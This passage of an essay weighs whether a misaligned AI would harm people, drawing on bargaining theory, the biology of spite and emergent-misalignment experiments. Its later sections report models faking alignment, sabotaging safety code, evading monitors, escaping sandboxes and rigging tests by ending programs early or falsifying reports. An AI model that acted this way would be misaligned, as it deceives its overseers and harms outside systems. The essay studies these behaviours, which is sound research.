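The economist Joshua Gans, in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, applies this to an AI far more intelligent than people. He argues that killing everyone would be difficult, and that we would be more of a threat to the AI if it went to war with us than if it left us alone. The Earth also has little to offer compared with the rest of the universe. And a patient AI that doesn't yet know which of the Earth's resources it will need has a reason not to wreck any of them. Gans allows that it might control us in other ways, perhaps without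 our noticing.

An AI that wanted distant resources would have to start with the energy and materials within reach, which are the ones we use, so the size of the universe is only partly reassuring. Even an AI that had nothing to fear from our weapons might want to restrain us, because we could build a rival AI.

Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, expects misaligned AIs to prefer working within the law. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicts that they will campaign for legal rights, get jobs, and buy what they need. He thinks such AIs could even leave people better off, since both sides gain from trade. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he bases this on a view common among social scientists, that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade for rational parties that have enough information and can negotiate.

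An example shows why such parties should be able to reach a deal. Suppose an AI and humanity both want resources worth 100. The AI has a 60% chance of winning a war for all of them, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 50 on average to the AI (60 − 10) and 30 to humanity (40 − 10). Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the AI more than 50 and humanity more than 30.

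They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that both problems are especially likely between AIs and humans. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do, and they can't look inside it to see how it reaches its decisions.

### Trade under the law

Salib and Goldstein think that present law makes conflict likely. An AI is its owner's property, and a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to delete or retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first, and people have a reason to strike before it does. The paper represents this with invented payoffs:

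| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted. A treaty against attacking doesn't help either, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

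Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, and the parties can keep making new ones. If each side could gain 5,000 by attacking and 3 from each trade, each would earn more from 1,667 trades than from an attack.

The calculation depends on how long the AI expects trade to last. If each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, the AI could expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, and would do better to attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if the AI discounts each successive trade by more than 0.06%, no number of trades would be worth 5,000. Contract rights make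 peace possible, but each side still has to believe that the other will choose it. A side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a possible outcome.

The paper also cites evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These findings suggest that trade gives people a reason to keep the peace, but the people involved needed each other in ways that an AI might not need us.

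### Whether a capable AI would use only narrow force

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that attacked people would have reason to use much more than the minimum force, even if force takes a lot of resources. An AI that killed only the chief executive who was trying to switch it off would face reprisals from many other people, so it would be safer to disempower everyone permanently. People who attack an AI have the same reason to disable it permanently. They note that this argument is less convincing if the victim could not strike back hard.

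An AI that is just strong enough to win might therefore do more damage than one that is much stronger. Zador made a related point when he argued that Russell's robot, if it were all-powerful, would not need to kill anyone because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Such a robot would do very little collateral harm, but people would have completely lost control of it.

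The argument from cost also gives no reason to spare bystanders who can't penalize those who harm them. A factory can deal honestly with its suppliers and customers while it poisons a river. Economists call such damage an externality, and Russell compared it to the harm a machine does to anything its objective leaves out. An efficient factory has no reason to pay for a filter unless a government taxes its pollution, and a government can do that only if it is stronger than the polluter.

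### When people have less to offer

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate" power, which could do serious damage but would run a real risk in an all-out war. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from us. They expect this stage to come later than many people think, because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost earnings, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower. An AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason.

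The example shows that Alice gains more by trading with Betty than by ignoring her, but it doesn't show that she gains more by trading than by robbing her. Betty needs food, a home and an office. An AI might be able to use the same land and energy to run more copies of itself, and those copies could do the tax returns too. It would then have to compare what it saves by hiring people with what it could gain by taking the resources that keep them alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that if people had nothing to offer, an AI's best strategy would again be to seize what they own.

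The same thing happens in the calculation about war. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 99% and the cost of fighting falls to 1, war is worth 98 to the AI, so people can bargain for at most 2. If people foresee this, they have a reason to attack while they are still strong, and an AI that expects them to do so has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible example of a war that began this way.

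Some proposals would make fighting less attractive to the AI. According to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, MacAskill wants developers to make advanced AIs very averse to risk, pay them for their work, and set up institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI would prefer a smaller, certain gain to a gamble on gaining everything. Salib and Goldstein also suggest in a footnote that people could build a system that would destroy resources the AI values if it ever took over. This would discourage an attack, but only for as long as the AI could not disable the system.

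If an AI could lose a war with people or still needs things they provide, harming them could set back its own goals, which is a good reason to expect restraint. To extend this argument to more powerful AIs, its supporters would have to show that people will keep enough bargaining power as AI improves. Otherwise an indifferent AI could keep every agreement until people were too weak to enforce them.

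## What malice does for humans, and whether training could reproduce it

If needless harm wastes resources, it is odd that people give up time and money to inflict it. They drag out divorces to hurt a former spouse, wreck the property of a neighbour who has done well, and spend hours abusing strangers online. Yudkowsky and Soares think vengefulness comes from neural circuitry with its own evolutionary history, and that a machine would lack this circuitry. But evolution presumably produced the circuitry because it was useful, and something similar might be useful to an AI in training.

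Spite means accepting a loss to yourself in order to harm someone, with the harm as the goal. Punishment uses harm to change what someone does. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys did it to any partner that had more than they did, whether or not it had stolen, which looks like spite.

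Watson and colleagues then tested 346 people online. Each could give up as many as 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three times that amount, and the partner could not respond. About 66% raised the partner's score, 25% left it alone and 8% lowered it. Earlier experiments had found more spite, but many of them let people do harm without giving up any points or gave them no way to be kind. The 8% figure may be too high, because only 9 of the 16 spiteful participants who later described their choice did so correctly.

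### When harming a rival pays

The biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection could favour spite. By his rule, a gene for a social behaviour spreads if

−C + RB > 0

Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors an act when RB > C. C is the cost to the animal that acts, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their relatedness, which measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the actor's genes. Harm makes B negative, so R must be negative too, meaning that the victim is less likely than average to share those genes. If C is 1 and B is −3, R must be below −1/3. This condition is hard to meet, because an ordinary stranger has an R close to 0.

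Edward O. Wilson added a second possibility, in which the harm benefits a third party related to the actor. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, found examples among insects. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. A worker is related to these nephews by 0.15 and to her brothers, the queen's sons, by 0.25. The colony raises one more brother for every nephew she kills, and the killing barely reduces her own reproduction because she has few chances to breed. Some fire ants also meet Hamilton's condition, since workers with a particular gene variant kill queens that lack it. But Hamilton and Wilson both expected spite to be unimportant in nature, and most animals that biologists have called spiteful probably gain something from the harm.

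Spite is easier to explain when competition is local. *Spite Versus Cheats*, which models bacteria that harm rival strains, found that selection favours harm most when competitors are nearby, and *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) reached a similar conclusion for spite in general. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) object in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that much of this harm is selfish rather than spiteful. Hurting one competitor leaves more for all the others, including the attacker. In a well-mixed population of N animals, about 1/N of that benefit returns to the attacker, so the return is large only when N is small.

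A contest between two agents shows why this matters. Each starts with 10 points and can pay 1 to cost the other 3.

| | B does nothing | B harms A |
|---|---|---|
| **A does nothing** | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 9 |
| **A harms B** | A 9, B 7 | A 6, B 6 |

If the agents care about points, harming the other is always a mistake, because it leaves an agent with 9 instead of 10, or with 6 instead of 7 if the other agent harms it too. If they care only about rank, harming the other always helps, because it turns a tie into a win or a loss into a tie. Both agents will then do it and finish with 6. In a contest among ten agents, though, one that harms a single rival drops to 9 while eight others stay on 10, so it falls from a tie for first to ninth place.

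Harming a rival in order to win is instrumental harm, not malice. But selection responds to results, so it could favour either an agent that works out when harm will help it win or one that simply likes to see rivals lose. The two would behave alike during the contest, but only the second would have a reason to keep hurting others afterwards.

### Anger and revenge

The psychologist Aaron Sell thinks that anger evolved as a way of bargaining for better treatment, though it often looks like a wish to hurt someone. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) defines a welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight one person gives to another's welfare. Someone with a ratio of 1/2 towards you would take a gain of 1 that made you lose 2, but not a gain of 4 that made you lose 9. In the formula G + wH, that person has a w of −1/2. You become angry when someone's behaviour suggests that their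 ratio towards you is lower than you think you deserve, and your anger pushes them to raise it.

This explains why an apology can end anger even without compensation, and why angry people usually shout or threaten before they attack. In 23 experiments across six cultures, including the Shuar of Ecuador, people judged that a victim would be angrier if the harm was large, the offender gained little, or the offender knew whom the act would hurt. The incidents were imagined, but the judgements fit the theory well. Anger of this kind is closer to a negotiating tactic than to malice, because its purpose is to get the other person to care more.

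People may keep seeking revenge after there is nothing left to negotiate. The economist Robert Frank began his book *Passions Within Reason* with the Hatfields' massacre of members of the McCoy family. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes the massacre as self-defeating. According to Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, Frank's explanation is that anger commits people to punishing a wrong however much doing so harms them, which gives others good reason not to wrong them.

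In an example from *Emotions*, a chapter of an online textbook, a customer threatens to complain about bad service. Complaining is worth −1 to the customer and keeping quiet is worth 1, so the company ignores the threat. But if the customer would also get satisfaction worth 3 from complaining, then complaining is worth 2. The company believes the threat and provides good service, so the customer never has to carry it out.

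*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory relies on the philosopher David Gauthier's discredited idea that a rational person can adopt a lasting disposition to act against their own later interests. In the model in *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2002), vengeful people survive alongside others in one long-run outcome and die out in another, so selection does not guarantee vengefulness even where it would be useful.

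People no longer seem to treat revenge as a deterrent, even if it evolved as one. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with AI and large-scale suffering, cites a review of the evidence. People in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. When they choose a punishment, they care more about whether it fits the offence than about whether it will prevent another. This is malice in the narrow sense, although it is directed only at wrongdoers.

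### Whether cruelty comes from hunting

A threat can work without anyone enjoying the victim's pain, so cruelty needs a different explanation. In *Cruelty's rewards* (2006), the psychologist Victor Nell traces it to predation. Hunting is hard work, and Nell argues that the prey's struggles, blood and death became rewarding to predators and later to human hunters. In Nell's account, our ancestors could inflict pain intentionally by about 1.5 million years ago, and cruelty became a way to gain and keep power. Nell thinks that public executions and violent entertainment still draw on the same rewards.

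Several critics replied in the same journal. Albert Bandura cited experiments in which signs of a victim's pain usually made people less aggressive, and noted that people do more damage when they cannot see or hear the suffering they cause. Ralf-Peter Behrendt objected that a predator can be excited by a hunt without enjoying the prey's pain. Mika Haritos-Fatouros, who has studied torturers, said they need no special personality, only certain social and political conditions. Schuster (2006), in *Nice idea, but is it science?*, complained that Nell proposed no research programme to test his theory. Fox, in *Compassion as an antidote to cruelty*, accepted much of the theory but argued that compassion is innate too.

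Bandura's evidence is a serious problem for Nell, whose case for the later stages depends heavily on anecdotes and historical examples. But if Nell is right, cruelty comes from a history of killing for food, and AI training includes no such history. A model could still learn to imitate cruelty from human writing.

### Which of these pressures AI training contains

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways that training could make an AI spiteful. Training might reward spite because it makes the AI's threats believable, or because it helps the AI win contests. The AI might also learn spite by imitating vengeful people, or a useful habit of punishing others might generalise badly.

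The clearest case of training that could encourage spite is a contest in which agents can interfere with one another and developers keep only the highest scorer, which recreates the payoff table above. Most language model training is different, because a model that predicts text or solves a mathematics problem has no rival to hurt. Even relative scoring need not encourage spite. In a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the training algorithm compares a model's answers to the same question, but no answer can sabotage another. The danger would grow if developers trained agents to trade, negotiate or fight against one another.

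The victims in such training would mostly be other AIs, so an agent might learn to resent its competitors without learning anything about humans. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* describes a contest game in Kenya in which people invested more in conflict with members of their own ethnic group than with outsiders, although the difference was statistically significant only for defence. For training to produce hatred of humans, it would have to make humans the rivals, or the AI would have to extend its hostility from other AIs to us.

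Language models already make some choices that look spiteful. In an example from *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B cooperated at first, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. *Outraged AI* (2025) tested whether models would accept a loss to punish someone who had divided 30 points unfairly, and reported that the models gave more weight to emotion than to the size of the loss.

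*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a stranger pattern in a game with four agents. Each agent could put up to 20 tokens in a shared pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. The agents could then pay to punish one another. Models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters punished the most generous players more than the others. They did this in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so they were not retaliating. Tests that replaced the word "punishment" with "fee" or "deduction" showed that the wording did not explain the pattern either. It could be spite, but these small models may have misunderstood the game.

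These results show that the setting affects how models behave, but none shows that competition in training taught them to be spiteful. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models competing in debates sometimes criticised their opponents unfairly to save themselves, and a fair judge made competitive behaviour less common. Going from four debaters to ten made little difference.

Harm can also be a losing strategy in a contest. *MemeEconomy* (2026) had ten agents compete for karma, the points that Reddit users give to posts. The three agents that chose harmful content least often took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. This harm fell on readers rather than on rivals, and moderation removed some of the posts. Training on such a contest would therefore favour harmless agents, provided the moderation was good enough. Penalties alone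 did not teach the agents to avoid harm during the game, since they chose harmful content 63% of the time after a removal and 35% of the time after a round without one. Part of that gap may arise because the most harmful agents had the most posts removed.

### Threats from an AI that does not enjoy harm

An AI could threaten people and carry out its threats without malice. For example, it might destroy a company's data after the company refused to pay, so that the next company would believe its threats. An AI that enjoys revenge might do the same thing.

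One way to tell vengeance from deterrence is to see whether an agent still punishes when punishment cannot influence anyone, because the offender will never act again and nobody else will find out. A vengeful agent still has a reason to punish in that case, but one that punishes only to deter does not. However, an agent may have committed itself in advance to punishing every offence, because a threat with exceptions is less convincing. It would then carry out a pointless punishment without enjoying it. A better test is whether the agent would rather people obeyed or defied it. An agent that uses threats to get its way wants obedience, while one that enjoys harm may hope for defiance because it provides an excuse to punish.

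Humans may have needed anger because they had no better way to commit themselves to carrying out threats. *Credible Threats* (2025) notes that Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on deterrence, assumed that people could make commitments, and it explains this ability through anger and frustration. An AI might instead hand control of a punishment to a program that it could not stop. Training would then be less likely to give it a desire for revenge, although its threats could be just as dangerous.

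Malice would also make bargaining harder. In the earlier example of a war over resources worth 100, both sides preferred any peaceful division that gave the AI between 50 and 70. Suppose the AI values each unit humanity loses as much as each unit it gains, so that w is 1. It would then reject any share below 60, because war would hurt people more than it hurt the AI. Both sides would still prefer a deal that gave the AI between 60 and 70 to war, but with this narrower range, a mistake about the other side's strength is more likely to lead to war.

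### Reversed goals

An AI might also become hostile because of a simple error. Hatred of people may be rare among all possible goals, but changing one sign in the formula, so that a negative w becomes positive, would turn an AI that cares about people into one that hates them.

OpenAI's researchers made an error of this kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people rated highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so training still favoured fluent text. The model learned to write fluent text of the kind that people would rate lowest, which the researchers called "maximally bad output".

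The model had no desire to make anyone suffer, and the only harm it could do was write unpleasant text. But the incident shows that training a system towards human preferences gives it the information it needs to act against them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a broader reversal in a reward model, a system that scores other models' answers during training. Researchers trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as the better one. It then gave harmful answers the higher scores in seven other subjects too.

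The researchers chose that harmful data deliberately. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that reversed preferences are common in real data too, and proposes a training method that allows for them. But random mistakes are much less dangerous than consistent ones. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, the average signal shrinks to 1 − 2e of the strength it would have if every label were correct, and it reverses only when more than half of the labels are wrong.

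### Whether a near miss could be worse than a random goal

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that almost succeeding at giving an AI human values could be worse than failing completely. A machine that makes paperclips would kill people for their atoms, but an AI with reversed human values would want them alive and suffering. The better such an AI understood what people value, the more effectively it could destroy those things.

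The essay compares this to a mistake during the 2016 US presidential election. An aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked whether an email warning him to change his password was real. A campaign IT worker meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

A near miss can cause suffering without reversing the AI's goals. An AI told to fill the universe with happy creatures might misunderstand happiness slightly and create minds with severe depression. This AI would not be malicious, and according to the essay it would probably cause far less suffering than a reversed one, because the suffering would be a side effect. In the essay's account, the risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to give AI human values, rises as people partly succeed, and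 falls again as they come close to getting those values exactly right.

For people who care mainly about preventing suffering, even a tiny chance of reversal could matter. Suppose the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could, and a reversed AI would produce the maximum. A one-in-a-million chance of such an AI would then double the expected suffering. The million is an invented figure, and the essay's author doubts that the conclusion holds overall, since an indifferent AI might also create vast suffering, for example by simulating minds in pain for some practical purpose. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* nevertheless lists AI designs that make near misses less likely as a research priority.

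A complete reversal of an AI's goal is unlikely because the error would have to turn the AI against human values while leaving intact its understanding of them and its ability to plan. If this happened during training, the AI would probably behave so badly that developers would notice, unless it was already capable enough to hide its aims. Developers can also check the goal in several independent ways and use computer memory that corrects random errors.

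### Why malice from training looks unlikely

Humans evolved with local competition, feuds and a need to make threats believable, but few of them want to hurt people in general. Macé and colleagues say that an unconditional preference for doing others serious harm is rare in humans, while the desire to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. If training did reproduce these pressures, it would be more likely to produce vengefulness towards particular offenders than hatred of humanity.

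The case for spite as a commitment device is also incomplete, because a vengeful disposition deters others only if they know about it. Macé and colleagues cite models in which selection does not favour such preferences when nobody can observe them. An AI in training might be able to read its opponents' intentions, but developers would have to build a setting that allowed this. It is also unclear whether a spiteful habit learned early in training would survive to become part of a capable AI's final goals.

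The same uncertainty makes prevention harder, but some precautions take little effort. Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their absolute results instead of their rank, giving them some reward for benefiting others, and removing vengeful behaviour from the examples they imitate. Rivals might take advantage of an AI they believed to be less spiteful, but Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small because the rivals would first have to discover that the AI had changed.

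## Experiments on motive: a malicious character or ruthless pursuit of a task

Researchers can also study motives directly, by training a model to do something wrong and seeing what else it does. Some models trained this way began to talk like villains and recommended harm that gained them nothing. Others did serious damage to get a high score, but behaved well when there was no score to get. In the formula G + wH, a villain gives harm to others a positive weight w, while a score-seeker can do harm even without a positive w, as long as w is too close to zero to deter it.

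### Models trained to write insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley's team reported that teaching a model to write insecure code had made it hostile in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the answers did not point out the flaw.

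Afterwards, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. The researchers repeatedly asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. About 20% of the rest were misaligned, compared with none before the training. In some, the model wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for some weaker models.

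The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user ask for the flaws, for example to teach a class. Models trained on this version did not become hostile. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as their content.

The Bayesian account of characters explains why a request would make such a difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant starts with a 1% chance of being malicious. A malicious character would slip a flaw into the code half the time, and a helpful one would do so 1% of the time. The chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to 34% after one flawed example and 96% after two. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, so the chance would stay at 1%.

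Even training on lists of numbers can have this effect. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue about 15,000 number sequences, and trained other models on the results, leaving that instruction out of the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained models gave some hostile answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data.

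We cannot infer how a model would behave in ordinary use from eight questions chosen to bring out bad answers, and asking what it would do as ruler of the world encourages it to answer like a tyrant. Betley and colleagues accept that their tests may not predict practical harm. Oddly for malicious characters, the models volunteered cruel advice to innocent users but usually refused openly harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. They also pursued no plan, which is consistent with Graham and colleagues' finding that such a model professes incompatible aims when asked the same question repeatedly. The hostile answers look like malice, but a takeover would require much more persistence.

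### Where the villain comes from

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity, and many correspond to a recognisable idea. They trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, as well as on insecure code. They then picked out the 1,000 features, from 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most.

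A feature might become more active without causing anything, so they also changed the features directly:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the network's activity at one layer, d is the feature's direction, and α is how strongly the researchers turn the feature up or down. They found ten features that were especially effective at making the original GPT-4o misbehave when turned up and at making the corrupted models behave well when turned down.

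The researchers named the most powerful feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona to escape its rules. When the researchers turned the feature up, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character.

Several of the other nine features are related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. This complicates the idea that the corrupted models wanted to hurt people, because someone who writes satirical bad advice doesn't want anyone to follow it. But sarcasm explains some models better than others. Training on absurdly bad advice tended to activate the sarcasm features, while training on subtly bad advice activated a feature for understatement and produced slightly more misalignment.

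Other evidence suggests that the network contained a villainous persona before the harmful training. Wang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, giving bad answers higher scores. A score contains far less information about how a villain behaves than a written example does, yet the models still became broadly misaligned. Some models mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

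*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test. Its authors found a small group of directions, shared by four unrelated subjects, in a model that had received no harmful training. They then trained the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activity. For a single direction v of length 1, the calculation is:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

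This removes only the part of the activity that lies along v. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

The features seem connected with fiction and other writing about villains. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to such features in four models, and repeatedly found stories of villainous characters, domination and harmful agents. This supports Amodei's view that models pick up destructive motives from human writing. However, finding text that matches a feature does not prove that the text created the feature.

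*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Anna Soligo's team suggesting that training algorithms find a broad change to a model's character more easily than a change limited to a single kind of bad answer. This may be why training can turn the whole character bad.

The malicious character also seems easy to remove. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and retrained it on about 120 pieces of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the rate to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

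Misalignment may be harder to remove than it seems. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments by Jan Dubiński's team in which models retrained on harmless data showed no misalignment on general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the harmful training. Diluting the harmful data had the same effect. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers. A model may therefore have a malicious persona that appears only in response to unusual prompts, much as one prompt produced "SupremacyAGI".

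### Cheating that led to sabotage

In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave models bad examples. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic tested a more realistic case, in which a model learns to cheat because cheating earns a high score.

Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes the method MacDiarmid's team used. The team gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick is to end the program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests never run. Another is to change the test report so that every result appears as a pass. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks where these tricks would work, taken from Claude's real training. In a second version, they described the tricks in the prompt instead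 of in documents.

According to Intelligibberish's *Teach a Model to Cheat, Watch It Learn to Deceive* (2026), the model's scores on every test of misalignment rose sharply when it learned to cheat. When researchers asked it a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hidden motives while pretending to be aligned in 50% of its responses. It also cooperated with fictional attackers. When asked to work on a safety research project's code, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. The Decoder reports that it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being caught.

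Not all of this requires malice. A model that wants high scores has a reason to weaken the tools that would catch it cheating, and so does a model with almost any other goal its developers would want to remove. The IBTimes UK headline *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* presents reward as the model's hidden aim. Helping attackers is harder to explain this way, unless the model expected a reward for it.

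IBTimes UK reports that the severe misalignment almost disappeared when the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable. Anthropic now uses this method, called inoculation prompting, when training Claude. According to The Decoder, prompts that strictly forbade cheating made lying and sabotage more likely.

Marks and colleagues illustrated this remedy with the school play, and the blogger thezvi explains it in much the same way in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The result also matches Betley's control, in which the user requested insecure code, so writing it was innocent.

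Ordinary safety training worked less well. The Decoder reports that it made the model behave in chats, while the model remained misaligned when programming.

### A model that pursued scores

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published another experiment on cheating, with a different result. They trained a model of the same size class as Claude Opus on 80 environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Anthropic had used these environments in real training and knew that models could cheat in them. The researchers named the trained model Hacker Opus.

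In simulations, Hacker Opus caused serious harm. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that it tried to escape from its sandbox, the closed-off computer where it was supposed to work, attacked internal systems and those of outside organisations, altered the function that calculated its reward, and tried to evade safety monitoring. The model had not behaved like this before it was trained on flawed tasks. One simulation copied the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Hacker Opus broke in too, to get the answers to a test.

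The model behaved quite differently when nothing indicated that its response would be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to "go rogue". Researchers could get it to do such things by saying that they would grade its response and making the grader clearly visible. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought rewards beyond its current task.

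Hacker Opus stopped doing harm when the grader was removed and harm could not raise its score, so the harm was a means and not an end. Removing the grader is like giving the coffee robot its coffee to see whether it still resists being switched off. Hacker Opus also wasn't simply mistaken about the harm, since in one simulation it attacked an outside system after describing that system as real. Under the *Model Penal Code*, this would count as acting purposely, but it is not malice in the narrow sense.

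This result is awkward for both sides of the argument about indifference. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine has no concern for people, while Hacker Opus refused to hurt them in ordinary conversations. Thorstad hoped that an agent's other values would stop it from pursuing one goal too far, as his stop him from robbing banks. Hacker Opus seemed to have such values, but they didn't restrain it when a score was at stake.

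OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for models that form a picture of their grader and adjust their behaviour to what they predict it will reward. The grader could be a person, a test, a scoring model used in training, or a monitor that watches the model at work. A model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, or to protect some other goal, since a model that scores well can avoid being modified.

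The two kinds of reward-seeker could behave identically until nobody was grading them. A model that wants only approval would then have no reason to do harm, while a model with another goal might start to pursue it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models are probably closer to wanting approval for its own sake. Hacker Opus showed no self-preservation, which fits this, but a more capable model might hide such a goal, so developers cannot rely on its apparent absence.

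Hacker Opus's training had an unusually high concentration of bad tasks, but ordinary training contains some too. ITmedia reports that when Anthropic reviewed its real training environments in April 2026, more than 10% had problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings or opportunities to cheat. Two months earlier, the company had discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases where Claude models entered real outside systems, and the company does not think that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment in those cases or in general.

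Cheating rates now vary widely between different companies' models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while models from several other companies cheated in more than 10%.

### Why cheating had different effects

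Other researchers have tried to reproduce the malicious character that emerged in November 2025, with mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, gave models that anyone can download about 70,000 documents describing three ways to cheat, then trained the models on hard programming problems. Two sizes of the Olmo 3 model learned to cheat in two training runs each.

| Model | Hostile answers to general questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
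|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

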